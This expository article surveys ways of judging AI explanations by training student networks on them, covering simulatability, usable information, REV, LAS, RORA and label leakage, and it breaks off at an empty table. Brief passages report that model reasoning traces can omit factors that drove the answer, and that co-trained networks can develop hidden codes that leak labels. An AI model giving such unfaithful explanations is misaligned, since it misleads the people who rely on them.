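# Neural networks as stand-ins for human learners in tests of explanations

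## Why explanations are tested on learners, and why the learner is often a network

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of these models are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and store what they learn in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining what such a model does. One way to tell good explanations from bad ones is to give them to a learner and measure what the learner can predict afterwards. A person is the obvious choice of learner, but researchers very often use a second neural network instead, because it is quick to train and can be trained on thousands of explained examples.

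An explanation here is anything a learner receives that conveys why a model produced an output or how to produce it. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. One explanation for a negative label would highlight the words "poorly acted", an example from Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*. This is a feature attribution, which scores or highlights the parts of an input that mattered to a model's output. Some attribution methods delete words one at a time and record how much the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the review, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on them, and uses that model's weights as scores.

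A rationale explains the same output with a written reason, such as "the reviewer thinks the cast ruined the film". If the classifier is a language model, it may also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and might go through the review's praise and complaints in turn. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies these three forms side by side. Worked examples like those in school textbooks also count as explanations, since they show how to produce an answer.

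Different methods give very different explanations of the same output. Pruthi and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on a sentiment classifier and compared the top 10 per cent of words ranked by each. Two random selections of that size would share about 10 per cent of their words. LIME's selection shared between 11 and 16 per cent with each of the others, and only one pair of methods shared more than 30 per cent. With so little overlap, the methods can hardly all be identifying the words that mattered most to the classifier's output.

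### Plausibility, faithfulness and informativeness

What would make one of these explanations better than another? Researchers have meant at least three things by it.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this holds regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation accurately reflects how the model works. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked.

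*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the usual tests change the input. If "poorly acted" drove the classifier's verdict, deleting those words should lower its confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve the verdict.

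An explanation is informative if a learner can do something with it that the learner could not do before. Usually that something is prediction.

In the film review, "poorly acted" is a very plausible highlight, but whether it is faithful depends on the classifier. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a classifier for which it might well not be. The paper's method searches for small edits that change a classifier's output. On reviews from the film site IMDb, the edits that turned a negative verdict into a positive one removed low scores such as "4/10", and inserted high ones, more often than expected from the frequency of those scores. In one case the classifier called an edited review negative although its wording was overwhelmingly positive. The classifier may have ignored the rest of a review when it contained a score.

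Suppose the review of the badly acted film also gave it "4/10", and that this score determined the model's prediction. Highlighting "poorly acted" would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting "4/10" would be faithful and also informative, because a learner who saw it would know to look for a score in the next review. A learner who saw only "poorly acted" would predict incorrectly whenever the wording and the score disagreed.

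An explanation can be faithful without being informative. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a complete list of a classifier's parameters would contain everything needed to predict its outputs, but no person could use it. Pruthi and colleagues note that a student network given all the weights could reproduce the classifier perfectly, so they admit only explanations in a form people can read.

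An explanation can also be informative without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see highlighted punctuation learn to distrust the output and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Real language models show a milder form of this mismatch. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that reasoning traces read convincingly while omitting factors that changed the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, nonetheless found that such traces, and justifications the models wrote afterwards, helped people predict the models' answers to altered versions of a question.

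Giving explanations to a learner measures their informativeness. The result is only indirect evidence about the other two properties, and a good result should not reassure anyone who needs faithfulness for its own sake. One such person is the judge in another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, who reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

### Simulatability and three levels of evaluation

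Simulatability is the standard name for how well a learner given explanations, whether human or machine, can predict the explained model's outputs. Simulation accuracy measures this as the share of unseen inputs on which the learner's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, if the film classifier follows the ratings in reviews, the learner should predict "negative" for a glowing review that ends in "4/10".

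Prediction is a reasonable but incomplete test of understanding. A person who understands why a model makes its decisions should be able to predict them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. Some who predicted accurately nevertheless described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

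- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher checks whether the explanations lead to better diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation, for instance, a participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output.
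- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable property, such as how few features a model uses, and treats it as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Each level is cheaper to run than the one before it, but tests less directly whether an explanation helps people with a real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property in question. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. They leave open which proxies are good.

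A network that learns from explanations does not fit neatly into this scheme, because its task comes from the human-grounded level but no human is involved. Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition still seems to apply, so someone has to show, through tests with people, that the proxy tracks what it replaces.

### Why researchers replace people

The best-known simulation study with people shows why researchers looked for a substitute for human participants. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics and tested five explanation methods, including LIME. They used two models, one that classified excerpts from film reviews and one that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

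In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal estimated the effect of the explanations from the change in accuracy between the two rounds. They kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs so that no explanation could give away an answer. They also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so a participant who judged the reviews on their merits would score no better than chance. A second, counterfactual test showed participants an input with its explanation and asked them to predict the model's output on an edited version.

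The 39 completed tests, with 2,166 responses, showed two clear effects. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that explains an output by pointing to a similar known case raised it by between 9 and 10 points in the counterfactual test. No method had a definite effect on the film reviews. Even the two positive results warrant some caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold that many will produce one false positive on average.

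The other methods may still have helped. The margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points in either direction, so the study could not have distinguished a method that helped by 4 points from one that did nothing. Participants also complained that they could not remember what they had learned from the examples while making predictions. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they went on to answer correctly, so asking for their opinion could not replace testing them.

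More participants would narrow the margins of error, and recruiting them need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues ran experiments with 1,150 people online and put the cost of evaluating one method in one scenario at about $50. Training each participant for longer is harder, even with more money. Colin and colleagues gave each person 15 training images, and Hase and Bansal used 16 examples. A participant who spent half a minute on each of a thousand reviews with explanations would need more than eight hours. Pruthi and colleagues, however, could train networks on thousands of examples and repeat the training for every method they wanted to compare. They also prefer networks because people arrive with their own ideas about what makes a review negative, and those ideas may get in the way of learning what the model does.

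In practice, most explainability researchers do not test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because it rests on a search of titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five had tested with users.

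The most common replacement for human learners is a faithfulness score, which researchers compute from the model and the explanation without any learner. They assume that explanations with high scores will help people. Colin and colleagues tested this assumption for attributions on images and found that none of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted which methods would help people; some of the least helpful methods had among the best scores. However, when Baer and colleagues later varied the correctness of explanations directly, people predicted worse with explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. But the drop from 70 to 55 per cent made no further difference, and even fully correct explanations helped only some participants. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports only weak agreement between automated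 scores and human ratings for explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different output.

Training a network on the explanations keeps a learner in the test. Pruthi and colleagues introduce the idea with a university admissions committee. Future applicants who want to know how the committee decides study past applicants' files and outcomes, and try to predict the next decision. Suppose the committee attaches an explanation to each past decision. If the explanations are any good, applicants who read them should predict future decisions better than applicants who saw only the files and outcomes. An explanation like "We received far too many applications" would not help them.

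In the automated version, a teacher model takes the place of the committee, and a student model takes the place of the applicant. The teacher is the model whose outputs someone wants to explain and predict. The student is a network trained on those outputs, with or without explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference they make to the student's accuracy on new inputs, which come without explanations. More recently, researchers have begun to prompt large language models to act as the applicant without further training, again because human studies are costly, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

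In Pruthi and colleagues' framework, students and teachers can be either models or people, and the definitions work equally well for both. But an applicant who reads "poorly acted" or "weak references" already knows English, has a lifetime of opinions, and remembers files poorly. A student network takes in the same words as a signal that adjusts its parameters over thousands of examples. It is therefore unclear how much a network's learning from an explanation shows about whether a person would learn from it.

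## Correlation with labels, usable information and leaked answers

The simplest way to test an explanation on a network is to train the network to predict a label from the explanation. If a network can predict the verdict on a film from only the sentence "the reviewer thinks the cast ruined the film", the sentence must contain information about that verdict. Researchers can give the network the explanation alone and measure its accuracy, or give it both the explanation and the input and measure the improvement over a network that receives only the input. If the labels are numbers, such as star ratings, researchers can report the correlation between predicted and actual values instead.

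### True answers and model outputs

"Label" can mean either the true answer or the output of the model being explained, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, the film classifier bases its output on scores such as "4/10". If a glowing review contains a low score, a network that relies on the highlighted score will predict the classifier's output correctly but get the true answer wrong.

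Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used the true answers to two collections of problems for which people had written rationales. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

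Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5-Base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, as predictors. On the three-option version of CoS-E, accuracy was 69.2 per cent with only the question and options, 84.8 per cent with the human-written rationale and options but no question, and 90.4 per cent with all three. Adding the rationale to the original input therefore raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on CoS-E, compared with about 8 on e-SNLI.

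Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a T5 model to produce an answer and a rationale together. On CoS-E, the predictor did 6 points worse with these rationales than with none, probably because the model answered only about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, and when it chose a wrong answer it wrote a rationale for that answer. Such a rationale might still have been very helpful to a reader who wanted to predict what the model would say. They acknowledge that a low score on their measure can come from poor rationales or from poor answers. They scored the predictor against the true answers rather than the model's because they also ran the model on corrupted inputs, where its outputs often degenerated into strings that no predictor could anticipate.

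Those corrupted inputs came from a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's answers and rationales depend on each other inside the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasing random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. On three-option CoS-E, answers and rationales both survived moderate noise and collapsed at about the same noise level. If only the answers had collapsed, the rationales could hardly have come from the same process. The researchers also removed the input words that had most influenced the answers and retrained the model, which hurt the rationales more than removing random words did. Removing the words that had most influenced the rationales had the same effect on the answers. Passing such tests is necessary for a model's rationales to be faithful, but not sufficient.

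### Usable information

Accuracy is a coarse measure. If an explanation raises the probability that a predictor assigns to the correct label from 0.55 to 0.99, accuracy stays the same, because that label was already the most probable.

Information theory offers a finer measure, called mutual information. As Claude Shannon defined it, the mutual information between an explanation and a label is how much knowing the explanation reduces uncertainty about the label. But this definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but anyone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. In Shannon's theory,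 processing a message also cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, so decrypting the messages adds no information.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of predictors, which they call V. The usable information that an explanation X provides about a label Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The term H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the best predictor in V is given the explanation. Each predictor f takes an explanation x and assigns a probability to every possible label. Its loss on one example is −log f[x](y), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label y. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is one half, and 6.6 bits if it is one in a hundred. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve.

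H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average loss the predictors can reach when they receive an empty input (∅) instead of the explanation and can rely only on how common each label is. Subtracting the lowest average loss with the explanation from H_V(Y|∅) gives how much the explanation can reduce the loss.

The class V stands for the learner. It might contain every function that a certain kind of network can compute, or only linear functions of word counts. It could also contain every function that a human reader can apply to a sentence, although nobody knows how to write that class down. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical label, with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the label's variance multiplied by the share of it that a linear regression accounts for.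 The squared correlation is thus a special case. V must also include predictors that ignore the explanation, so usable information is never negative.

Researchers estimate usable information by training one network with the explanations and one without, then comparing their average losses on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and that richer classes of predictors need more examples. However, the definition uses the best predictor in the class, regardless of how much training it takes to find it. A network trained on ten thousand explanations may come close to that predictor even if a person who has read sixteen does not.

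*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to the internal representations of networks. If a representation encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form, it may contain a lot of information about the label, but a linear predictor can use very little of it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, used the measure to score highlighted words and written explanations on a single scale. They note that usable information can be larger or smaller than mutual information.

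### One hundred reviews, three explanations

Suppose a classifier has labelled 50 film reviews positive and 50 negative, and V contains networks that can read English but cannot break ciphers. Without an explanation, their best prediction is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a log loss of one bit per review.

Now suppose each review comes with an explanation in a plain sentence. For 80 reviews, the sentence makes the output obvious ("the reviewer thinks the cast ruined the film"), so the best predictor assigns the correct label a probability close to 1 and its loss is close to zero. For the other 20, the sentence doesn't help ("the reviewer compares the film with the director's earlier work"), and the loss stays at one bit. The average loss is 0.2 bits, so the usable information is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits.

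The next case encrypts the same sentences. Anyone with the key could recover them, so their mutual information with the labels is unchanged, but no predictor in V can do better than chance. The final case replaces every sentence with one that states only the verdict, such as "the classifier labelled this review negative".

| Explanation | Best accuracy | Mutual information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
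| Plain sentence | 90% | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Same sentence in cipher | 50% | 0.8 bits | 0 bits |
| Bare statement of the verdict | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The zero for the cipher depends on the class of predictors. Suppose the cipher always replaces a given English word with the same invented word. A predictor that treats words as arbitrary symbols and learns from training examples which symbols go with which label will do exactly as well on the invented words as on English. For that predictor, the enciphered sentences provide 0.8 bits. A person would find the sentences meaningless, at least until they had worked through a great many examples. So a measurement of usable information for a network applies to people only to the extent that the network has the same abilities and limits as people in using the explanation.

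Even an excellent rationale can't raise a network's score on a question it can already answer without help. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) finds that this affects existing measures, because the networks used as readers are pretrained on large amounts of text, which makes it hard to separate what the rationale contributed from what the network had already learned. The paper proposes readers without pretraining, which behaved more consistently on most of its tests. But these readers resemble people even less, because they start without any language.

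### Measuring what a rationale adds to the answer

Stating only the verdict gets the highest score in the example, though it explains nothing. That is the right result for Chan and colleagues' purpose, which is to measure how consistent a rationale is with a label. Nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself, so they require any good measure of consistency to give it the top score. Someone who wants to know why the classifier called a review negative needs a different measure.

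Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to subtract what a restatement of the answer already provides. For each question and answer they construct a vacuous rationale, which merely joins the two into a statement. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two networks to predict the answer. The baseline network receives only the vacuous rationale b. The other network receives b together with the rationale r under test. If g′ is the baseline network and g the other, the score for one example with answer y is

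REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r,b](y)

The score is positive if the rationale makes the answer more probable than the restatement alone did, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it points to a different answer. A rationale like "mushrooms spoil quickly unless they are cold" should score above zero, and another restatement about zero.

The baseline sentence contains the answer, but the baseline network does not receive the question, so it has to identify which part of the sentence is the answer. On open questions, a rationale can therefore still improve the prediction.

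Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a collection of commonsense questions with careful human-written rationales. Vacuous rationales scored low on REV, as intended, but high on two older measures based on accuracy. People who judged rationales from four sources for 230 of the questions ranked the sources in the same order as REV did. REV also made finer distinctions than the accuracy-based measures, which returned exactly zero for more than half of 250 rationales written by the language model GPT-3. A zero could mean either that the rationale was useless or that the predictor had not needed it.

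REV does not measure whether an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues used it to score the intermediate reasoning of two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77 per cent correctly and LaMDA 59 per cent, but GPT-3's average REV score was 0.92 and LaMDA's was 0.99. This is appropriate for someone who wants to predict a model's outputs, since wrong outputs need explaining too. REV also does not measure whether the rationale is true.

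A more serious problem arises when the possible answers are few and fixed. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that the subtraction works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the label. In the example with 100 reviews, "This review is negative" states the label outright, so the baseline loss is zero and no rationale, good or bad, can improve on it. Something similar may have happened on e-SNLI, where Chen and colleagues obtained a score of only 0.08 for human-written rationales, against 0.79 on ECQA. They attribute the low score to the rationales, many of which follow a template. But one of their baselines reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", and the word "indicates" already suggests that the first sentence implies the second.

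Jiang and colleagues also found that a rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than the 0.284 for the human-written rationales in ECQA. A human reader would already have the question, but the network presumably used the restatement to tell which part of the vacuous sentence was the answer.

*Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) later adapted the measure to rationales, written as questions and answers, that are meant to help a model rewrite a negative thought more positively. The scores were positive on all three datasets. In this version the baseline contains the original thought but no restatement of the answer, so a rationale that included the finished rewrite would score very well.

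### Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the answer without conveying why it is the answer. If the explanations simply stated the answer, a researcher who read a few of them would notice. Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose an attribution method highlights the first word of a film review whenever the classifier's output is positive and the second word whenever it is negative. The highlights look like ordinary, if rather poor, feature attributions. A network that receives them will discover the code after a few examples and predict every output correctly. An attentive person might do the same, but neither will have learned anything about how the classifier judges films.

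When researchers train an explaining network and a reading network together and reward both for correct predictions, the two can develop such a code without anyone designing it. Pruthi and colleagues mention that the explaining network could produce a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. Language models prompted to predict from explanations can also exploit leaked answers.

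Good explanations usually reveal the answer, so discarding every explanation that does so would discard most of the good ones. For example, anyone who reads that the cast ruined the film will guess that the verdict was negative. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that a network could identify the answer from a human-written rationale alone about 85 per cent of the time for CoS-E and 97 per cent for e-SNLI. They do not consider this a fault in the rationales. But a high score could come from the reason or from the leaked answer, and accuracy and usable information do not distinguish the two.

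### Adjusting the score for leakage

Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, to keep leaking explanations from dominating the score. They train a network to predict a model's outputs, and during training they randomly leave out either the input or the explanation. The same network can then make three predictions for each example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone, the example goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group they compute the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input. LAS is the plain average of the two gains, whatever the sizes of the groups:

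LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose that 90 of the 100 reviews fall into the leaking group. The network predicts 72 of their outputs correctly from the review alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. It predicts 6 of the other 10 correctly from the review alone and 5 with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. Accuracy over all 100 reviews rises from 78 to 95 per cent, a gain of 17 points, but LAS is the average of 20 and −10, or 5 points.

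The adjustment can change which explanations score higher. One of the models that Hase and colleagues tested on CoS-E wrote rationales to support answers it had already given. The network predicted 92 per cent of the answers with these rationales and 90 per cent with human-written ones. After the adjustment, the human rationales scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3.

Averaging also makes the score unstable when one group is small. In the example with 90 and 10 reviews, a single changed prediction in the smaller group moves the score by 5 points. If 99 explanations leak, the one remaining review determines half the score. Assuming the leaking group still gains 20 points, LAS is 60 if the explanation corrects the network's prediction on that review, 10 if it makes no difference and −40 if it makes a correct prediction wrong. If all 100 leak, the formula divides by zero. Pruthi and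 colleagues also object that averaging does not remove the leak. An explanation that only states the verdict still produces its full gain within the leaking group, and that gain counts for half of the score.

The grouping is also questionable. "The cast ruined the film" goes into the leaking group along with "the verdict is negative", because the network can predict the output from either. Whether an explanation leaks depends on the reader. Three of the researchers took the network's place on 600 examples, and their results on leakage differed from the network's on 132 of them. In 87 of these, the researcher could predict the output from the explanation but the network could not.

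LAS can also miss the first-word code when the network receives the highlighted word as text without its position. From the word "the" alone, the network cannot determine whether the word came first or second in the review. With the review as well, it can find the word's position and infer the output. LAS would therefore count most of these explanations as non-leaking and credit them with a large gain.

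### Training a network to ignore leaked answers

Jiang and colleagues divide a rationale into a part that leaks the label and a remainder, and try to measure only the information the remainder adds to the input. The two parts are hard to separate in ordinary sentences, so their method, RORA, approximates the division in three steps.

- They train a very small network to predict the label from the rationale alone, and use an attribution method to find the words it relies on. A small network cannot follow an argument, so the words it depends on are likely to be shortcuts such as "the answer is true".
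- They have a language model fill in those words again for each possible label. A rationale that ended in "the answer is true" now also exists in a version that ends in "the answer is false", while the correct label stays the same.
- They train a larger network on all the versions, and penalise it if the best way of using its internal features differs from one version to another. Words that agree with the label in one version and contradict it in the next are of no use to this network, so it has to rely on the rest of the rationale.

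The RORA score is the log-probability that this network gives to the correct label, minus the log-probability from a network that received only the input. Deleting the suspicious words would be easier but can leave gaps that also reveal the answer. In English, a gap before the main verb often means the missing word was a negation, and in pilot experiments the networks learned to use such traces.

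Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For a question about Chuck Norris and horses, the human-written rationale is a list of three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared these lists with three doctored rationales: the facts followed by "The answer is True", the question and answer joined into a statement, and the answer alone. A good measure should give the facts about the same score with or without the added answer, and give the other two rationales a much lower one. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

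| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Question and answer joined | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| Usable information beyond the question | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA passes the test. LAS is undefined here because every explanation leaks the answer, and all the other measures score a bare answer higher than the facts.

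RORA also agreed with people better than REV did. For 229 questions, crowdworkers rated how much new information the rationales of four language models contained. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the crowdworkers did. Its scores for individual rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. However, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

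The method assumes that anything a very small network can pick up is a leak. This is reasonable for yes-or-no questions about horses but doubtful for film reviews, because a small network can easily learn that "ruined" goes with negative verdicts, and RORA might then discount the word that conveys the reason. A leak that the small network misses stays in the score. The first-word code would probably go undetected again, since the small network also receives the explanation without the input.

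The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a wide range of settings gave the expected order, but very strong penalties pushed all the scores towards zero. A researcher can see that something has gone wrong with doctored rationales because the right order is known in advance, which is not the case with real ones. Like REV, RORA does not check whether a rationale is true.

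### Withholding explanations at test time

The student-teacher test of Pruthi and colleagues avoids the problem because the student gets no explanations when it makes its predictions, so the first-word code is useless to it. Students trained on a code of this kind mostly did no better than students trained without explanations. The test also doesn't require anyone to decide which explanations leak the answer or which words in them do so.

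The drawback is that the test measures only whether an explanation teaches the student something that carries over to other inputs. That is a fair requirement for the film classifier, which follows scores in every review. But the facts about people and horses, though a good reason for one answer, will hardly help anyone with the next question, which may be about the Great Wall of China. A doctor who reads an explanation alongside a diagnosis also wants to understand the patient at hand, and a test that removes the explanation before the prediction cannot measure whether it helped with that.

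Unlike REV and RORA, the test also cannot score a single explanation, because a student's accuracy reflects the whole set it was trained on. The result depends, too, on how the researchers get the student to use the explanations. A person can simply be told that highlighted words mattered to the classifier, but a network needs a training procedure that uses the highlights, and different procedures can produce different gains from the same explanations.

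## Measuring how much explanations help a student network

The student-teacher test of Pruthi and colleagues compares two student networks of the same design, one trained with explanations and one without.

### Two training sets

The researcher runs the teacher on n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and records each output, f_T(xᵢ). The first training set, D, consists of the pairs (xᵢ, f_T(xᵢ)). The second set, E, contains the same pairs, plus an explanation e_T(xᵢ) of each output. Neither set includes the true answers.

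Training on D produces the student f_D, and training on E produces the student f_E. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on unseen inputs, and neither receives explanations at this stage. The simulation accuracy of a student f_S is

A(f_S, f_T) = average over test inputs x of 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the student's prediction matches the teacher's output and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation gain is the difference between the two students:

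explanation gain = A(f_E, f_T) − A(f_D, f_T)

Explanations could help a student learn to imitate the film classifier that relies on scores like "4/10". In most reviews the wording and the score agree, so a student that sees only reviews and outputs has little evidence about which one the classifier follows. Highlights on the scores would show that it follows the score. Suppose the wording and the score disagree in 100 of 1,000 test reviews. A student that follows the wording matches the classifier on 900 reviews, and a student that has learned to follow the score matches it on all 1,000, so the gain is 10 percentage points. If they disagree in only 20 test reviews, a student that has learned the same thing gains 2 points.

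The gain also varies with the student and its training, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several students, training-set sizes and training procedures.

### How a student network takes in highlighted words

Pruthi and colleagues tried two training procedures, and the first works through the student's attention. Attention is a mechanism that gives each word a weight when a network combines information from a text, and the weights add up to 1. Attention regularisation adds a penalty to the student's training loss if its weights differ from the highlights:

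penalty = λ × KL(α_exp ‖ α_student)

Here α_student is the student's attention over the words of the review. The explanation becomes a second set of weights, α_exp, which is equal for all highlighted words and almost zero for the rest. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(α_exp ‖ α_student) = Σⱼ α_exp(j) × log[α_exp(j) / α_student(j)]

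The sum runs over all the words j. If an explanation highlights 10 words in a review of 100, each of them has a weight of 0.1 in α_exp. A student that spreads its attention evenly gives each word 0.01, and the divergence is log(0.1/0.01), or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. If the student puts half of its attention on the highlighted words, in equal shares, the divergence falls to 0.7. It reaches zero when all the attention is on those words. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of λ, but the accompanying text describes the aim as reducing the divergence, so the sign is probably a slip.)

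The other procedure, multitask learning, gives the student a second task. It must predict the teacher's output and also predict which words the explanation highlights. The loss adds up the two kinds of error:

L = −Σᵢ [log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ)]

In this formula, yᵢ is the teacher's output and eᵢ is the explanation. The student uses the parameters θ for both tasks and φ only to predict highlights. Learning to find highlighted words therefore changes parameters that the student also uses to classify the review. If the highlights are unrelated to the teacher's output, learning to predict them should not help the student classify reviews.

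### Checks with human highlights

Before comparing explanations from models, Pruthi and colleagues checked that their procedures could detect explanations that ought to help. They used film reviews with human labels and human highlighting of the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. The student was BERT, a pretrained language model. Its percentage accuracy in predicting the human labels was as follows.

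| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Highlights through attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Highlights through multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |

With attention regularisation, the student learned as much from 600 highlighted reviews as from 1,200 without highlights. Multitask learning gave no improvement with 600 reviews and only small improvements with more, presumably because the student first had to learn the extra task.

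The researchers then damaged the highlights by removing each highlighted word with a probability that they raised in steps from 0 to 1. The student's accuracy fell as the damage increased, with a correlation of −0.72. This shows that the measure responds to missing highlights, but not how it would respond to highlights on the wrong words. Pruthi and colleagues call this notion of quality simple.

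In a test on question answering, the same explanations helped a student network much more under one training procedure than another. The questions came with passages of text and with human explanations that linked phrases in the two. For the question of who plays Mabel's voice on the television series *Gravity Falls*, the explanation links "mabel" in the question to "Mabel Pines" in the passage. The student was scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted answer and the expected one. With 500 examples and no explanations, it scored 28.9. Attention regularisation, which used information about which words belonged to a link but not which phrases were paired, raised the score to 31.2. Rewarding the student for directing attention from each question phrase to its partner in the passage raised the score to 37.3.

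The gains from explanations also shrink as training data grows. When a question-answering model replaced the human teacher, its explanations raised the student's score above what it learned from answers alone by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 with 4,000. With 16,000 examples, the explanations no longer helped.

### Comparing attribution methods

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified IMDb reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Seven attribution methods each selected the most important tenth of the words in every review. The methods included LIME, attention explanations, integrated gradients and layer conductance. Attention explanations use the teacher's attention weights as importance scores. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Layer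 conductance does something similar for the neurons in one layer of the teacher.

Pruthi and colleagues added three controls. One group of students received no explanations, and another received a random tenth of the words as explanations. The third received what the researchers call trivial explanations, a version of the first-word code that highlights the first tenth of a review for a positive output and the second tenth for a negative one.

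Some students were BERT models like the teacher, and others were BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and can be built with or without attention. The table shows simulation accuracy, in per cent, for four combinations of student and procedure.

| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 examples | BERT, multitask, 4,000 examples | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 examples | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 examples |
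|---|---|---|---|---|
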